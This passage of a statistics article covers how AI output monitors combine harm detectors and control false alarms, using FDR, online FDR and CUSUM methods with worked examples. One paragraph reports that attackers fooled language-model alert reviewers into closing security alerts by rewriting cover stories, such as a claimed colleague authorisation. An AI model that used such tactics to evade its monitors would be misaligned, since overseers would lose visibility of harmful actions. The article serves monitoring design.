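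The same procedure corrects the false positive rate of Fisher's method, because the operator can set the cut-off by ranking Fisher's sums on harmless outputs instead of using the chi-square table. With a correlation of 0.3, the cut-off would rise from 32 to about 46, and the ransom note, at 45.6, would fall just below it. The method would still be poor at detecting harm in only one of eight categories.

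*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea across the steps of a task. It describes a guardrail for AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. The guardrail scores each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. To allow for the many steps in a long task, Lin and colleagues take the highest risk score from each safe task in the calibration data and set the threshold from the distribution of those maxima.

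If the sample has too few safe tasks to support the chosen false positive rate, their formula sets the threshold at the highest score seen. The guardrail can still raise alarms, unlike a monitor that relies on conformal p-values, but its average false positive rate may be higher than the operator chose.

The calibrated thresholds also produced false alarms at a higher rate on other kinds of tasks. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds on a benchmark of tasks in which risk builds up gradually, and the false positive rate on unseen tasks from that benchmark was 3.7%. All the false positive rates they report for this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, so 3.7% is probably one false alarm among 27 safe tasks. With the same thresholds, the rate was 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on three other benchmarks. The new tasks were probably not exchangeable with the calibration tasks.

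### When several detectors look for the same harm

Rules that add up evidence or require agreement make much more sense within one category. A k-of-m rule raises the alarm when at least k of m detectors fire. If every detector has a false positive rate r and they err independently, the combined rate is the sum, over every i from k to m, of

C(m, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)^(m − i)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i detectors out of m. The table applies this to four self-harm detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, as in the running example. It assumes independence for detections as well as for false alarms.

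| Detectors that must fire | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 4 | 3.9% | 39,400 | 99.8% |
| Any 2 of 4 | 0.059% | 590 | 97.3% |
| Any 3 of 4 | 0.0004% | 4 | 81.9% |
| All 4 | 0.000001% | 0.01 | 41.0% |

In the table, the two-of-four rule detects more than a single detector does and raises a seventeenth as many false alarms, but most of this advantage depends on the detectors being independent. If the false flags of each pair of detectors have a correlation of 0.3, the rule's false positive rate is between 0.31% and 1.8%, at least five times the figure in the table.

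*VSCOUT* raises an alarm when at least two of its four indicators do. If the indicators are independent and each has a false alarm rate of r, the combined rate is approximately 6r², because there are six pairs of indicators. A combined rate of 1% would therefore allow about 4.1% for each indicator, compared with 0.25% under Bonferroni. In the tests, two of the four indicators had a nominal rate of 5%. The formula would give 1.5% if all four had that rate, but the average combined rate on simulated data without faults was 4.2%. Correlation between the indicators may not explain the whole gap. One indicator raised an alarm if any of several methods did, so its rate may have been well above 5%.

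Detectors for the same problem are sometimes meant to disagree. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot monitor with two parts. One judges from the current camera images whether the task is failing, and the other predicts what the robot's next actions will lead to. The monitor raises the alarm if either part exceeds its threshold. Requiring both would block the alarm when the current images still look normal, which is exactly when the prediction is useful.

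In four simulated settings, the combined monitor gave earlier warnings than either part alone. Its balanced accuracy was 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher than the better part's in three settings and 1.0 point lower in the fourth. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Liu and colleagues calibrated the two thresholds separately rather than dividing one false-alarm allowance between them, and in the fourth setting the extra false alarms evidently lowered balanced accuracy more than the extra detections raised it.

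A method for detecting hallucinations (confident but incorrect answers) is closer to the rules in this section. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) sample 20 answers to each question and calculate several scores for how much the answers disagree. Some scores group the answers by meaning, one compares the wording, and another treats the similarities between answers as a network. The method uses 1,000 questions that the model answered reliably to convert each score into a conformal p-value, then applies a version of Simes's rule to the p-values.

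In this version, Li and colleagues divide every limit by two safety factors. The first is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which makes the rule valid under any dependence between the scores. The second is a number slightly above 1, which allows for an unlucky calibration set so that the limit holds with a chosen confidence if the set is large enough.

At a false positive rate of 10%, the method caught more hallucinations than any of the seven individual scores in all 12 combinations of three question sets and four language models. Its lead over the best individual score ranged from 0.01 to 5.6 percentage points, so an operator who already knew which score would work best would often gain little from the method. But the best score varied between combinations. The wording score caught about 71% of hallucinations in one combination and none in another.

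Across a larger set of tests, the method had an average AUROC of 89.4%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty case a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Majority voting and averaging the scores both reached 87.2%, slightly below the best individual score's 87.5%. Scores that work poorly can still worsen the method's results. On one set of questions with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, several scores did poorly, and two individual scores beat the combination.

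These results don't carry over directly to eight harm categories, because all seven scores are signs of the same fault. A hallucination tends to raise several of them together, which is when Simes's rule has an advantage over Bonferroni. With eight separate harms, the correction for dependence would lower the limit for a lone small p-value from 0.00125 to 0.00046. On the bell-shaped curves, the detection rate for a single harm would fall from 56% to about 44%. The corrected rule is more lenient than Bonferroni only when at least three p-values are small.

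An operator with several detectors per harm can combine their results in two stages, first within each harm and then across harms. Suppose two self-harm detectors give a text p-values of 0.01 and 0.02. The operator calculates Fisher's sum for the pair, 17.0, and counts how many harmless outputs have a sum at least as high. If 30 of 9,999 do, the p-value for self-harm is 31/10,000, or 0.0031. The chi-square table would give 0.0019 because it ignores the overlap between the two detectors. The operator then compares the self-harm p-value with those for the other seven harms and uses only the smallest.

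### Combining raw scores and learning the combination

Many systems skip p-values and combine the detectors' scores directly. One common formula is noisy-OR:

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₘ)

The combined score has the same form as the combined false positive rate of independent detectors, with scores in place of rates. If the scores are not true probabilities, several low scores can produce a high combined score. For example, a harmless answer that scores 0.1 in each of eight categories gets a combined score of 0.57.

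*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several ways of combining scores in computer security. The experiment simulated a large company's systems under 26 types of attack, and the monitor collected warning signals about each person, device or service over several hours. The last column gives the recall (the share of attacks detected) that each method reached before it exceeded ten false positives a day.

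| Way of combining the signals | Recall | False positives a day | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.61 | 399 | 0.02 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.62 | 290 | 0.10 |
| Noisy-OR, counting agreement between detectors, not rules | 0.58 | 78 | 0.18 |
| Maximum | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Rarity-weighted noisy-OR | 0.62 | 30 | 0.49 |

The maximum, which uses only the strongest signal, had by far the lowest recall, but it also raised hardly any false alarms. When limited to ten false positives a day, it did better than the sum or the ordinary noisy-OR. Its low recall fits the attacks, which left several weak traces in different places. Harm categories usually leave one strong trace, so the ranking could well be different for a monitor of AI outputs.

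The rarity-weighted version had the same recall as the ordinary noisy-OR but about a tenth as many false positives. It divides each signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f is how many times a day the rule behind the signal fires. A score of 0.8 counts as 0.73 if the rule fires once a day and as 0.08 if it fires 90 times. The ordinary version already discounted frequently firing rules, but only mildly. Weighting by rarity has some of the same effect as using p-values for harm detectors, because a high score from a detector that often fires on harmless material counts for less.

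The weighting has a weakness because the count f includes correct alarms as well as false ones and changes with the traffic. P-values from a fixed set of harmless outputs would not change in this way. When Canale's simulated company began installing 300 new harmless programs a day, the signal for a program never seen before became common, and recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 0.70 to 0.05. In an AI monitor, a new jailbreak that produced a lot of self-harm advice would reduce the weight of the self-harm detector when the operator needed it most.

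An operator can also train a model to combine the scores instead of choosing a formula. Canale trained two such models on three simulated runs and tested them on seven others. A stacking model, which learns how to weigh the detectors' results, reached a recall of 0.59 with at most ten false positives a day, compared with 0.45 for the rarity-weighted formula on the same runs. A simpler model, which multiplied the evidence from the signals as if they were independent, reached only 0.37. Training a model is therefore no improvement if it wrongly assumes, as Fisher's method does, that the signals are independent.

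Improving the individual detectors helped about as much as improving the formula. Canale added exceptions to the detection rules for harmless activity that had triggered them before, as security teams do. With these exceptions, the rules alone reached a recall of 0.52 with at most ten false positives a day, and adding rarity weighting raised recall to 0.63. All these figures come from a simulation in which every system kept complete logs, and Canale regards the positive results as best cases. On one set of real login records, the methods found an attack within their false-positive limit only once.

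A model trained to combine the categories for AI outputs would need labelled examples of every harm, including the rare ones, and it might work less well on harms missing from its training data. An operator can still control the model's false positive rate by treating its result as the score of one detector and calibrating that score on harmless outputs held out from training. The alarm would no longer indicate a category unless the operator also kept the separate p-values.

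### One specialist per output, or a second check per alarm

Another way to avoid eight chances of a false alarm is to run only one detector on each output. A small model called a router predicts the most likely harm and sends the output to the matching detector. For example, it sends a medical answer to the self-harm detector and a program to the malicious-code detector. If each detector has a false positive rate of 1% on the harmless outputs it receives, the combined rate is also 1%, with no correction for multiple testing.

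On the bell-shaped curves, each specialist would then catch 80% of the harmful outputs that reach it. Bonferroni catches 56% at the same combined false alarm rate, so routing is better if the router sends more than about 70% of harmful outputs to the right specialist. Routing also saves computing, but a misrouted output never reaches the one detector that could have caught it, and an output that contains two harms is checked for only one.

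The condition on the false positive rate is harder to meet than it looks, because the harmless outputs that reach the self-harm detector are the ones that most resemble self-harm advice, such as the nurse's answer about paracetamol. A detector that flags 1% of all harmless outputs may flag a much larger share of these. The operator therefore has to calibrate each specialist detector on the harmless outputs that the router sends it, which could make the thresholds much stricter.

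A second check instead works as an "and" rule. After all the detectors run, a slower model reviews each alarm and closes those it classifies as false, so an alarm stands only if both stages flag the output.

Canale tested this with two of Google's language models on the simulated security alerts. They reduced false positives from about 33 a day to about 3, but recall fell from 0.53 to between 0.30 and 0.37. Between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the first stage had detected no longer had any alert. An attacker who could keep rewriting a cover story, such as a note that a colleague had authorised the action, got the models to close many more alerts. Plain instructions to ignore the alert rarely worked.

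If those rates applied to the running example, the operator would gain little by loosening the thresholds and adding the second check. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per detector, the detectors raise 8,000 false alarms and 531 correct ones a day. A check that closed 90% of the false alarms and between 31% and 44% of the correct ones would leave 800 false alarms and about 300 to 370 correct ones. The stricter rate of 0.0125% gives a similar result without a second check, which saves the operator more than 8,000 model calls a day.

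A second check is more useful when it can't overrule strong evidence. In Canale's recommended system, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to a person, and the model may close the others only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 depended on the model's verdict. The model reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of those 25. In three new runs, it lost four attacks.

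## Limiting the share of false alarms in a review queue

The rules so far apply to one output at a time. A review queue collects alarms from many outputs, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reviews spent on false alarms. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting this rate because a wrong finding often does less damage when there are many findings. For example, ten false alarms are a much more serious problem in a queue of 20 than in a queue of 1,000.

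### Ten p-values at a 10% target

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) works on a whole batch of tests. For a monitor, each test is a pair of one output and one harm category, such as the nurse's answer and self-harm advice. With m pairs and an FDR target of α, the operator does the following:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the j-th smallest with jα/m.
3. Find the largest j whose p-value is within its limit.
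4. Flag that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value.

The table applies this to ten invented p-values with a target of 10%. It also shows the limits set by the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY), a stricter version.

| Rank | p-value | BH limit | BY limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
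| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.0341 |

BH flags the first five pairs, Holm's method flags three, and BY flags two. Bonferroni also flags two, because its limit is 0.01 for every pair.

BH can flag a pair whose p-value is above its own limit. If the fourth p-value were 0.044 instead of 0.025, it would exceed its limit of 0.04, but BH would still flag that pair because the fifth p-value is within its limit.

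The limits come from an estimate of the share of false alarms in the queue. If all ten pairs were harmless, flagging every p-value up to 0.045 would produce 0.45 false alarms on average, which is 9% of a queue of five. Flagging every p-value up to 0.08 would produce 0.8, or 13% of a queue of six. BH gives the longest queue for which this estimate stays within the target.

### What each procedure assumes about dependence

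Bonferroni and BY stay within their targets however the p-values depend on each other. To do this, BY divides every BH limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, the same sum that corrects Simes's rule for the worst case. The sum is 2.93 for ten pairs and about 16.5 for the eight million pairs in a day of the running example. At that size, BY with a 10% target is as strict as BH with a target of about 0.6%.

BH keeps to its target if the p-values are independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that BH also does so under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS requires that a larger p-value for one harmless pair does not make large p-values less likely for the others.

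Conformal p-values that share one calibration set are slightly dependent. If the set happens to contain unusually high-scoring outputs, every new output gets a larger p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that these p-values satisfy positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate.

The same dependence invalidates Fisher's method as a test of whether a batch contains any unusual outputs. The correlation between the p-values of two harmless outputs is only 1/(n + 2) for a calibration set of n outputs, but these correlations add up over a large batch. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

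Their proof for BH requires two conditions that a monitor can easily violate. The first is that each output has a single score, but eight detectors give each output eight p-values. These can be negatively dependent. For example, program code may raise the malicious-code score and lower the harassment score. The second is that the harmless outputs are independent of each other, and replies from the same conversation usually aren't.

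BH may well stay close to its target even without meeting the single-score condition, but an operator who wants a guarantee can meet the condition by running BH separately for each category or by using the joint calibration described earlier to give each output a single p-value. With joint calibration, however, the alarms would not show which category of harm was involved.

The guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration sets, unless the operator uses the adjusted p-values described earlier.

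### A strict target finds little when harm is rare

In the running example, only 1,000 of the day's eight million pairs are harmful. With the bell-shaped curves used earlier, BH would give approximately these results:

| FDR target | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Harmful outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 5 | 5% |
| 50% | 181 | 181 | 18% |
| 90% | 453 | 4,080 | 45% |

With a 10% target, the review queue has very few false alarms but contains only a twentieth of the harm. This is more because harm is rare than because BH is inefficient, since any other cut-off that let in only five false alarms would catch just as little. Some versions of BH loosen the limits by estimating how many of the tested items are harmless, but they gain almost nothing here because 99.99% of the pairs are harmless.

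The 10% target also needs a calibration set of about 1.5 million harmless outputs, because the p-value cut-off would be about 0.0000007. With the 39,999 outputs suggested earlier for the weighted budget, the smallest possible p-value is 0.000025. BH could then flag pairs only if at least 2,000 of them had that p-value, and on an average day only about 390 would.

BH has to run on all the pairs that the detectors tested, not only those that have already passed a loose threshold. Suppose the operator first keeps every pair with a p-value of 0.01 or less, which leaves about 80,000 false alarms and 800 correct ones. Every remaining p-value is below 0.1, so BH with a 10% target flags them all, and 99% of the queue is false alarms. If the operator does filter first, dividing each remaining p-value by 0.01 before running BH gives nearly the same queue as running it on all eight million pairs.

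### How a common harm hides false alarms about a rare one

Benjamini and Hochberg's argument for the FDR assumes that correct findings make up for wrong ones. This is reasonable if the findings are of the same kind, but even many correct alarms for sexual content don't make up for a false alarm for weapons help, especially if different people review the two categories.

Suppose a service checks 100,000 outputs for sexual content and weapons help. Sexual content occurs in 2,000 of them and weapons help in five, and both detectors give every harmful output an extremely small p-value. If the operator runs BH on all 200,000 output-category pairs with a target of 10%, the many correct alarms for sexual content push the cut-off up to about 0.0011. At that cut-off, each detector raises about 110 false alarms.

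The FDR for the whole queue is 9.9%, as the operator intended. However, 111 of the 116 weapons alarms (96%) are false. Reviewers who specialise in weapons might reasonably conclude that their detector is broken.

Running BH separately for each category prevents this. The weapons cut-off drops to about 0.000006, and the expected number of false weapons alarms falls from 111 to 0.7. The cut-off for sexual content rises to about 0.0022, which doubles that category's false alarms to 217, but these make up only 10% of its queue.

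But separate queues can miss much more of the rare harm. If the weapons detector had the bell-shaped curve of the running example, the separate procedure would flag none of the five harmful outputs on most days, while the pooled one would flag two or three. An operator might accept 111 false alarms a day to catch them. It is better to make that choice openly, by setting an error budget based on how much weapons help matters, than to let it depend on the amount of sexual content.

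Setting a 10% FDR target for each category also doesn't guarantee a 10% FDR for the combined queue. On a day without any harm, each of eight categories has up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If false alarms are independent across categories, the combined FDR could be as high as 57%.

### Two-level procedures from drug trials

Drug trials have a similar problem because researchers compare how often hundreds of kinds of adverse event, such as nausea or a rash, occur with and without the drug. *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data* (Mehrotra and Heyse, 2004) warns that false findings can needlessly complicate the safety profile of a safe drug or vaccine. The paper's method, now known as double FDR, groups adverse events by body system, such as the digestive system or the skin.

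The 2004 version represents each body system by one p-value and applies the BH adjustment both across the systems and to the events within each system. It flags an event only if the event and its system both pass. According to the documentation of the statistics program JMP, this version relies on simulations to control the FDR, while a later version by Mehrotra and Adewale avoids them by applying the adjustment three times.

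The later version first adjusts the p-values within each body system and uses the smallest adjusted value to represent that system. It then applies BH to these representatives to select systems. Finally, it pools all the events from the selected systems into a single family and applies BH to them, as Carragher explains in *c212.DFDR*, the manual page for an implementation in the programming language R.

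For a monitor, harm categories take the place of body systems, and which version is used matters a great deal. The table gives average numbers of alarms for the two-category example, with every limit set at 10%. The last column is for a day when no output contains weapons help.

| Procedure | Correct weapons alarms | False weapons alarms | False sexual-content alarms | False weapons alarms, day without weapons help |
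|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH on all pairs | 5 | 111 | 109 | 111 |
| BH for each category | 5 | 0.7 | 217 | 0.1 |
| Double FDR, 2004 version | 5 | 0.7 | 217 | 0.1 |
| Double FDR, later version | 5 | 111 | 109 | 11 |

The later version prevents false alarms in a rare category only while the category appears to contain no harmful outputs. On nine out of ten days without weapons help, it drops the whole category and raises no weapons alarms. Once the category passes, whether because of five harmful outputs or by chance, its pairs join the pool and all the false alarms return. An operator who wants to limit false alarms within each category should therefore avoid pooling in the last step.

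Pooling makes more sense in drug trials, where a body system contains a few dozen events rather than 100,000 outputs, and where one team judges the drug as a whole. For example, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, used the later version on 66 possible side effects of statins, grouped into 15 body systems. They combined data from 123,940 participants in 19 trials and set the FDR at 5%.

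The method flagged four side effects: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in urine composition and oedema (swelling caused by fluid). The last two had p-values of 0.0089 and 0.0071, above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0008. BH without groups could have flagged either of them only if at least ten outcomes had p-values below about 0.008, so the method probably flagged these two because of the grouping.

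Reith and colleagues also examined four trials that compared stronger with weaker statin treatment. Both liver findings appeared again, but the other two did not. Those two may still be real, since these trials had only 30,724 participants, but the result is a good reason to treat the findings on an FDR-controlled list as leads to check.

*The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, which covers research on medicines taken during pregnancy, also recommends double FDR over ordinary FDR control because it is simple and performs better. But it describes expert review of the resulting signals as the most important step.

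De Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, reviewed 18 methods that use groups of related events, seven of which control an error rate. They found that the results also depend on which events are grouped together, and recommend that experts clearly justify the groups. Most sources agree that researchers should define the groups before the analysis. An operator who splits hate speech into five narrow categories after seeing the alarms could change which alarms remain.

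### Deciding before the batch is complete

BH ranks all the p-values in a batch together, so it can't be applied until the batch is complete. This works for a queue that reviewers read once a day, but not for a monitor that must decide immediately whether to block an answer. Online FDR methods avoid the wait by setting the cut-off for each test in advance, using only the results of earlier tests.

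Foster and Stine introduced the main idea, alpha-investing, in 2008. The operator starts with a small error budget, called wealth. Each test uses some of it, and a looser cut-off uses more. Each alarm adds some back, because a longer queue can contain more false alarms without exceeding the target share. The wealth can never fall below zero.

A widely used version called LORD keeps the sum of the cut-offs so far within α times the number of alarms, or within α if there have been none. With a 10% target, the cut-offs can add up to 0.1 until the second alarm and to 2 after the twentieth. The reasoning is the same as for BH, because the sum of the cut-offs is the average number of false alarms if every output is harmless.

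One way to meet this condition is to start with a series of shrinking cut-offs that sum to the initial wealth, then, after each alarm, add a new shrinking series to the cut-offs that follow. The first alarm's series sums to α minus the initial wealth, and each later one sums to α.

The next table applies this to the ten p-values from before, in an arbitrary order. The target is 10%, the initial wealth is 0.05, and each series halves at every step.

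| Order of arrival | p-value | Cut-off | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.025 | no |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.013 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.031 | yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.066 | no |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.033 | no |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.016 | no |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.008 | yes |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.054 | no |
| 9 | 0.025 | 0.027 | yes |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.064 | no |

LORD flags four of the five pairs that BH flags. It misses the pair with a p-value of 0.045, which arrives after the cut-off has shrunk to 0.033. If the same p-values arrived from largest to smallest, LORD would flag none of them, because the cut-off would have shrunk to 0.00005 by the time 0.0005 arrived. The series used in practice shrink much more slowly, but the order still matters.

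SAFFRON, a later method, counts only tests with large p-values, say above 0.5, toward its estimate of false alarms, and counts each of those double. If all the outputs are harmless, about half the tests are counted, so the total is about the same as if every test counted once. If many outputs are harmful, their small p-values add nothing to the estimate, and the method can use looser cut-offs. This helps mainly when more than half of the tested outputs are harmful, which would be very unusual in monitoring.

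Alpha-investing can also repeat the pooling problem over time. Flagging a lot of obvious sexual content in the morning would build up wealth, which the monitor could then use to loosen its cut-offs for weapons help in the afternoon. Statisticians call this piggybacking. Tracking wealth separately for each category prevents detections of one harm from loosening the cut-offs for another, although false alarms can still piggyback on correct ones within a category.

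Gang, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control*, argue that alarms shouldn't all add the same amount of room for later alarms. Their method estimates the probability that each alarm is false, given its score and how common real findings currently are, and keeps the average of these probabilities over all alarms below the target. With a 10% target, an alarm that is 2% likely to be false adds 8 percentage points of room for later alarms, and one that is 25% likely to be false uses up 15. The method can always raise an alarm that is less than 10% likely to be false, so it never has to stop raising alarms altogether.

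This rule is attractive for a review queue because a p-value of 0.001 means something very different for a common harm than for a rare one. But the operator has to estimate the current rate of each harm, and with 125 cases in a million outputs, that estimate could be badly wrong.

### What happens when anomalies are rare

*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why online methods perform poorly on the kind of data used in monitoring. When anomalies are rare, extreme but normal values outnumber them, which makes any FDR target hard to meet. The cut-offs also keep shrinking as long as there is no alarm, so after a long quiet period even a blatant anomaly can fail to raise one, a problem known as alpha-death.

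An earlier remedy was a false discovery rate (FDR) with fading memory, which multiplies the weight of each past alarm by a factor δ, slightly below 1, at every new test. But the cut-offs still fell towards zero soon after an alarm. The proposed solution was to pause testing for a while, which meant ignoring every anomaly during the pause, however extreme.

Rebjock and colleagues instead set a minimum cut-off of αη(1 − δ), where the operator chooses the small constant η. With α = 10%, η = 1 and δ = 0.99, the cut-off never falls below 0.001. They proved that their version of LORD still controls a slightly modified FDR with fading memory, in which η is added to the number of alarms.

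Simulations compared the older methods with the new versions of LORD and SAFFRON on streams of 20,000 observations, with 100 streams for each share of anomalies tested, from 0.01% to 90%. As anomalies became rarer, the share detected by the older methods quickly fell to almost nothing. Their precision looked excellent only because they had stopped raising alarms. The new versions still found a substantial share of the anomalies and controlled the fading-memory FDR, although their ordinary precision fell.

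The loss of precision can be large for a monitor. With a minimum cut-off of 0.001, the self-harm detector in the running example would raise at least 1,000 false alarms a day and about 66 correct ones, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. The fading-memory FDR could still be at most 10%, because it averages over every moment, including the long stretches after the last alarm has faded.

Lengthening the memory reduces the false alarms but brings back the original problem. With δ = 0.99, an alarm loses half its weight after 69 tests, or about six seconds of traffic for one category. A memory of about a day's tests would require δ = 0.999999, which would lower the minimum cut-off to 0.0000001. Rebjock and colleagues leave the choice of δ open.

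They also tested their methods on measurements from computer servers, where 4.16% of the time points were anomalous. Neither the old nor the new versions matched the ordinary FDR target very closely, but both came much closer to the fading-memory target. The new versions detected more anomalies when the target was strict. For each time point, they used the smallest p-value across all the measurements, apparently without correcting for the number of measurements. This amounts to an alarm-if-any rule and may explain part of the inaccuracy.

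The most useful result for operators is probably a comparison in the appendix, where the new methods achieved about the same combinations of precision and detection rate as a fixed threshold. Their advantage is that users can set a precision target in advance without labelled anomalies. An operator who has already calibrated a fixed threshold on harmless outputs and has reviewers to measure its precision would therefore gain little by replacing it.

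### When one false alarm leads to another

The proofs that LORD and SAFFRON limit the share of false alarms apply only to p-values that are independent or meet the PRDS condition. Outputs from one conversation can cause trouble because false alarms come in runs. If the nurse's first question triggers a false alarm, the procedure gains wealth and loosens its cut-offs, which makes further false alarms on her next questions more likely.

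Dividing the cut-offs as BY does would protect against any dependence between tests, but the divisor grows with every test and eventually makes the cut-offs too small to be useful. Rebjock and colleagues suggest delaying the reward for an alarm until the tests that depend on it are over. This works if the operator knows how long the dependence lasts, and it controls a slightly different error rate.

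*e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is nothing to find, and the monitor raises the alarm when the e-value is at least 1 divided by the cut-off. The paper's main method, e-LORD, never restores wealth. An alarm only reduces the wealth that later tests use, because each test uses its cut-off divided by one plus the number of earlier alarms. A test with a cut-off of 0.01 uses 0.01 before the first alarm and 0.001 after the ninth.

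The tests can never use more than α in total. In LORD, by contrast, a new alarm also reduces the amount used by all earlier tests, which is risky if that alarm is false and more false alarms are likely to follow.

In simulations with 500 correlated tests, SAFFRON greatly exceeded the 5% target. LORD stayed within it, although no proof guarantees this for such data. The new methods also stayed within the target and detected considerably more than e-LOND, an earlier e-value method whose cut-offs follow a fixed shrinking series.

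Zhang and colleagues then applied the e-value methods to half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers from July 2014 to January 2015. The data contain five known disruptions, including a marathon and a snowstorm. With a 10% target, e-LORD flagged 47 time points, four of them outside the known disruptions, and e-LOND flagged 33, two of them outside. The test is small, and some of these outside points could have been real but unlabelled disruptions.

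e-LORD's guarantee still doesn't cover every kind of dependence, because its proof requires that a harmless output's e-value average at most 1 whatever alarms came before. If a false alarm in a conversation makes high scores on the next replies more likely, e-values calibrated on ordinary traffic won't meet this condition. e-LOND's guarantee holds under any dependence, but it detects fewer harmful outputs.

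Converting existing p-values into e-values also makes harmful outputs harder to flag. One valid formula is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of 50. A cut-off of 0.001 requires an e-value of at least 1,000, which means a p-value of 0.00000025 or less. The method is more practical if the operator can estimate directly how many times more likely a score is for harmful outputs than for harmless ones, as e-valuator does.

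e-LORD can also run out of budget during a long quiet period, and Zhang and colleagues offer a version with fading memory for that case. It limits only the fading-memory FDR, so an operator would still have to check the ordinary precision of the queue.

### Bad days and missed harms

Since the FDR is an average, a queue can meet a 10% target with no false alarms on nine days and only false alarms on the tenth. This is more likely when the tests are dependent, as when a popular new game leads thousands of users to ask harmless questions about explosives. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues report that some statisticians therefore prefer to limit the false discovery proportion, the actual share of false alarms in a batch. An operator could, for instance, require that this share exceed 20% on at most one day in 20.

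An FDR target also doesn't limit missed harms, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has an FDR of zero. Gang and colleagues measure misses with the missed discovery rate, the expected number of missed findings divided by the expected number of real findings. In the running example, the queue with a 10% FDR has a missed discovery rate of 95%.

A strict FDR target can also leave reviewers idle. The team from the earlier example can read 2,000 outputs a day, but at a 10% target it would receive about 53 and find 48 harmful ones. If it instead read the 2,000 pairs with the smallest p-values, it would find about 357 harmful outputs, though about 82% of the alarms would be false.

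## Watching for rising harm rates over time

To see whether a harm is becoming more common, the operator has to track a rate over time for each harm category, because a review queue doesn't show this. The rate could be the flag rate, which is the share of outputs that the detector flags, or an audited harm rate, which is the share that reviewers confirm as harmful. Eight categories give eight rates to track. A false alarm here means an alarm about a rate that hasn't risen.

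Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this kind of monitoring should become a central tool for deployed language models. Xie proposes scoring each interaction, for example for refusals or unsafe responses, and raising an alarm when the scores depart persistently from their normal pattern, but doesn't test such a monitor. Xie also warns that successive interactions depend on each other, which undermines many standard guarantees.

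### Why an hourly test always ends in a false alarm

Suppose the operator counts the self-harm flags every hour and raises an alarm whenever the count reaches a level seen in only 1% of normal hours. If the hours are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 720 hours (30 days) is 99.9%. With a stricter limit of 0.1%, the probability is 51% after 30 days and 99.9% after ten months. With any fixed limit above zero, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain, because the probability of having had none shrinks by the same factor every hour.

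Testing the running total since launch, instead of the latest hour, delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them. Successive totals share most of their data, so their errors are correlated, but random variation will eventually push the total past any fixed significance level.

The hourly test resembles Shewhart's rule, one of the oldest methods of factory quality control. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), the rule is easy to implement but can be very slow to detect small changes, because it ignores everything before the latest observation.

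### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum method (CUSUM) adds up evidence from many hours, so several slightly high counts can together trigger an alarm. Suppose the self-harm detector has the strict 0.0125% false positive rate from the earlier error budget and normally flags about 7 outputs an hour. The operator wants to know if the hourly count rises to 10, which would mean roughly three times as much self-harm advice.

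For each hour, the operator calculates how many times more likely the count would be at a rate of 10 than at a rate of 7. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, this evidence factor for a count of x is

(10/7)ˣ × e⁻³

The factor is below 1 for up to 8 flags and above 1 for 9 or more. CUSUM raises its previous value to 1 if it is lower, then multiplies it by the new factor. The usual version adds logarithms and resets to zero, which is equivalent. A related method, Shiryaev–Roberts, adds 1 to the previous value before multiplying. CUSUM keeps the evidence for the hour when the increase most likely began, while Shiryaev–Roberts sums the evidence over all possible starting hours.

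| Hour | Flags | Evidence factor | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 0.37 |
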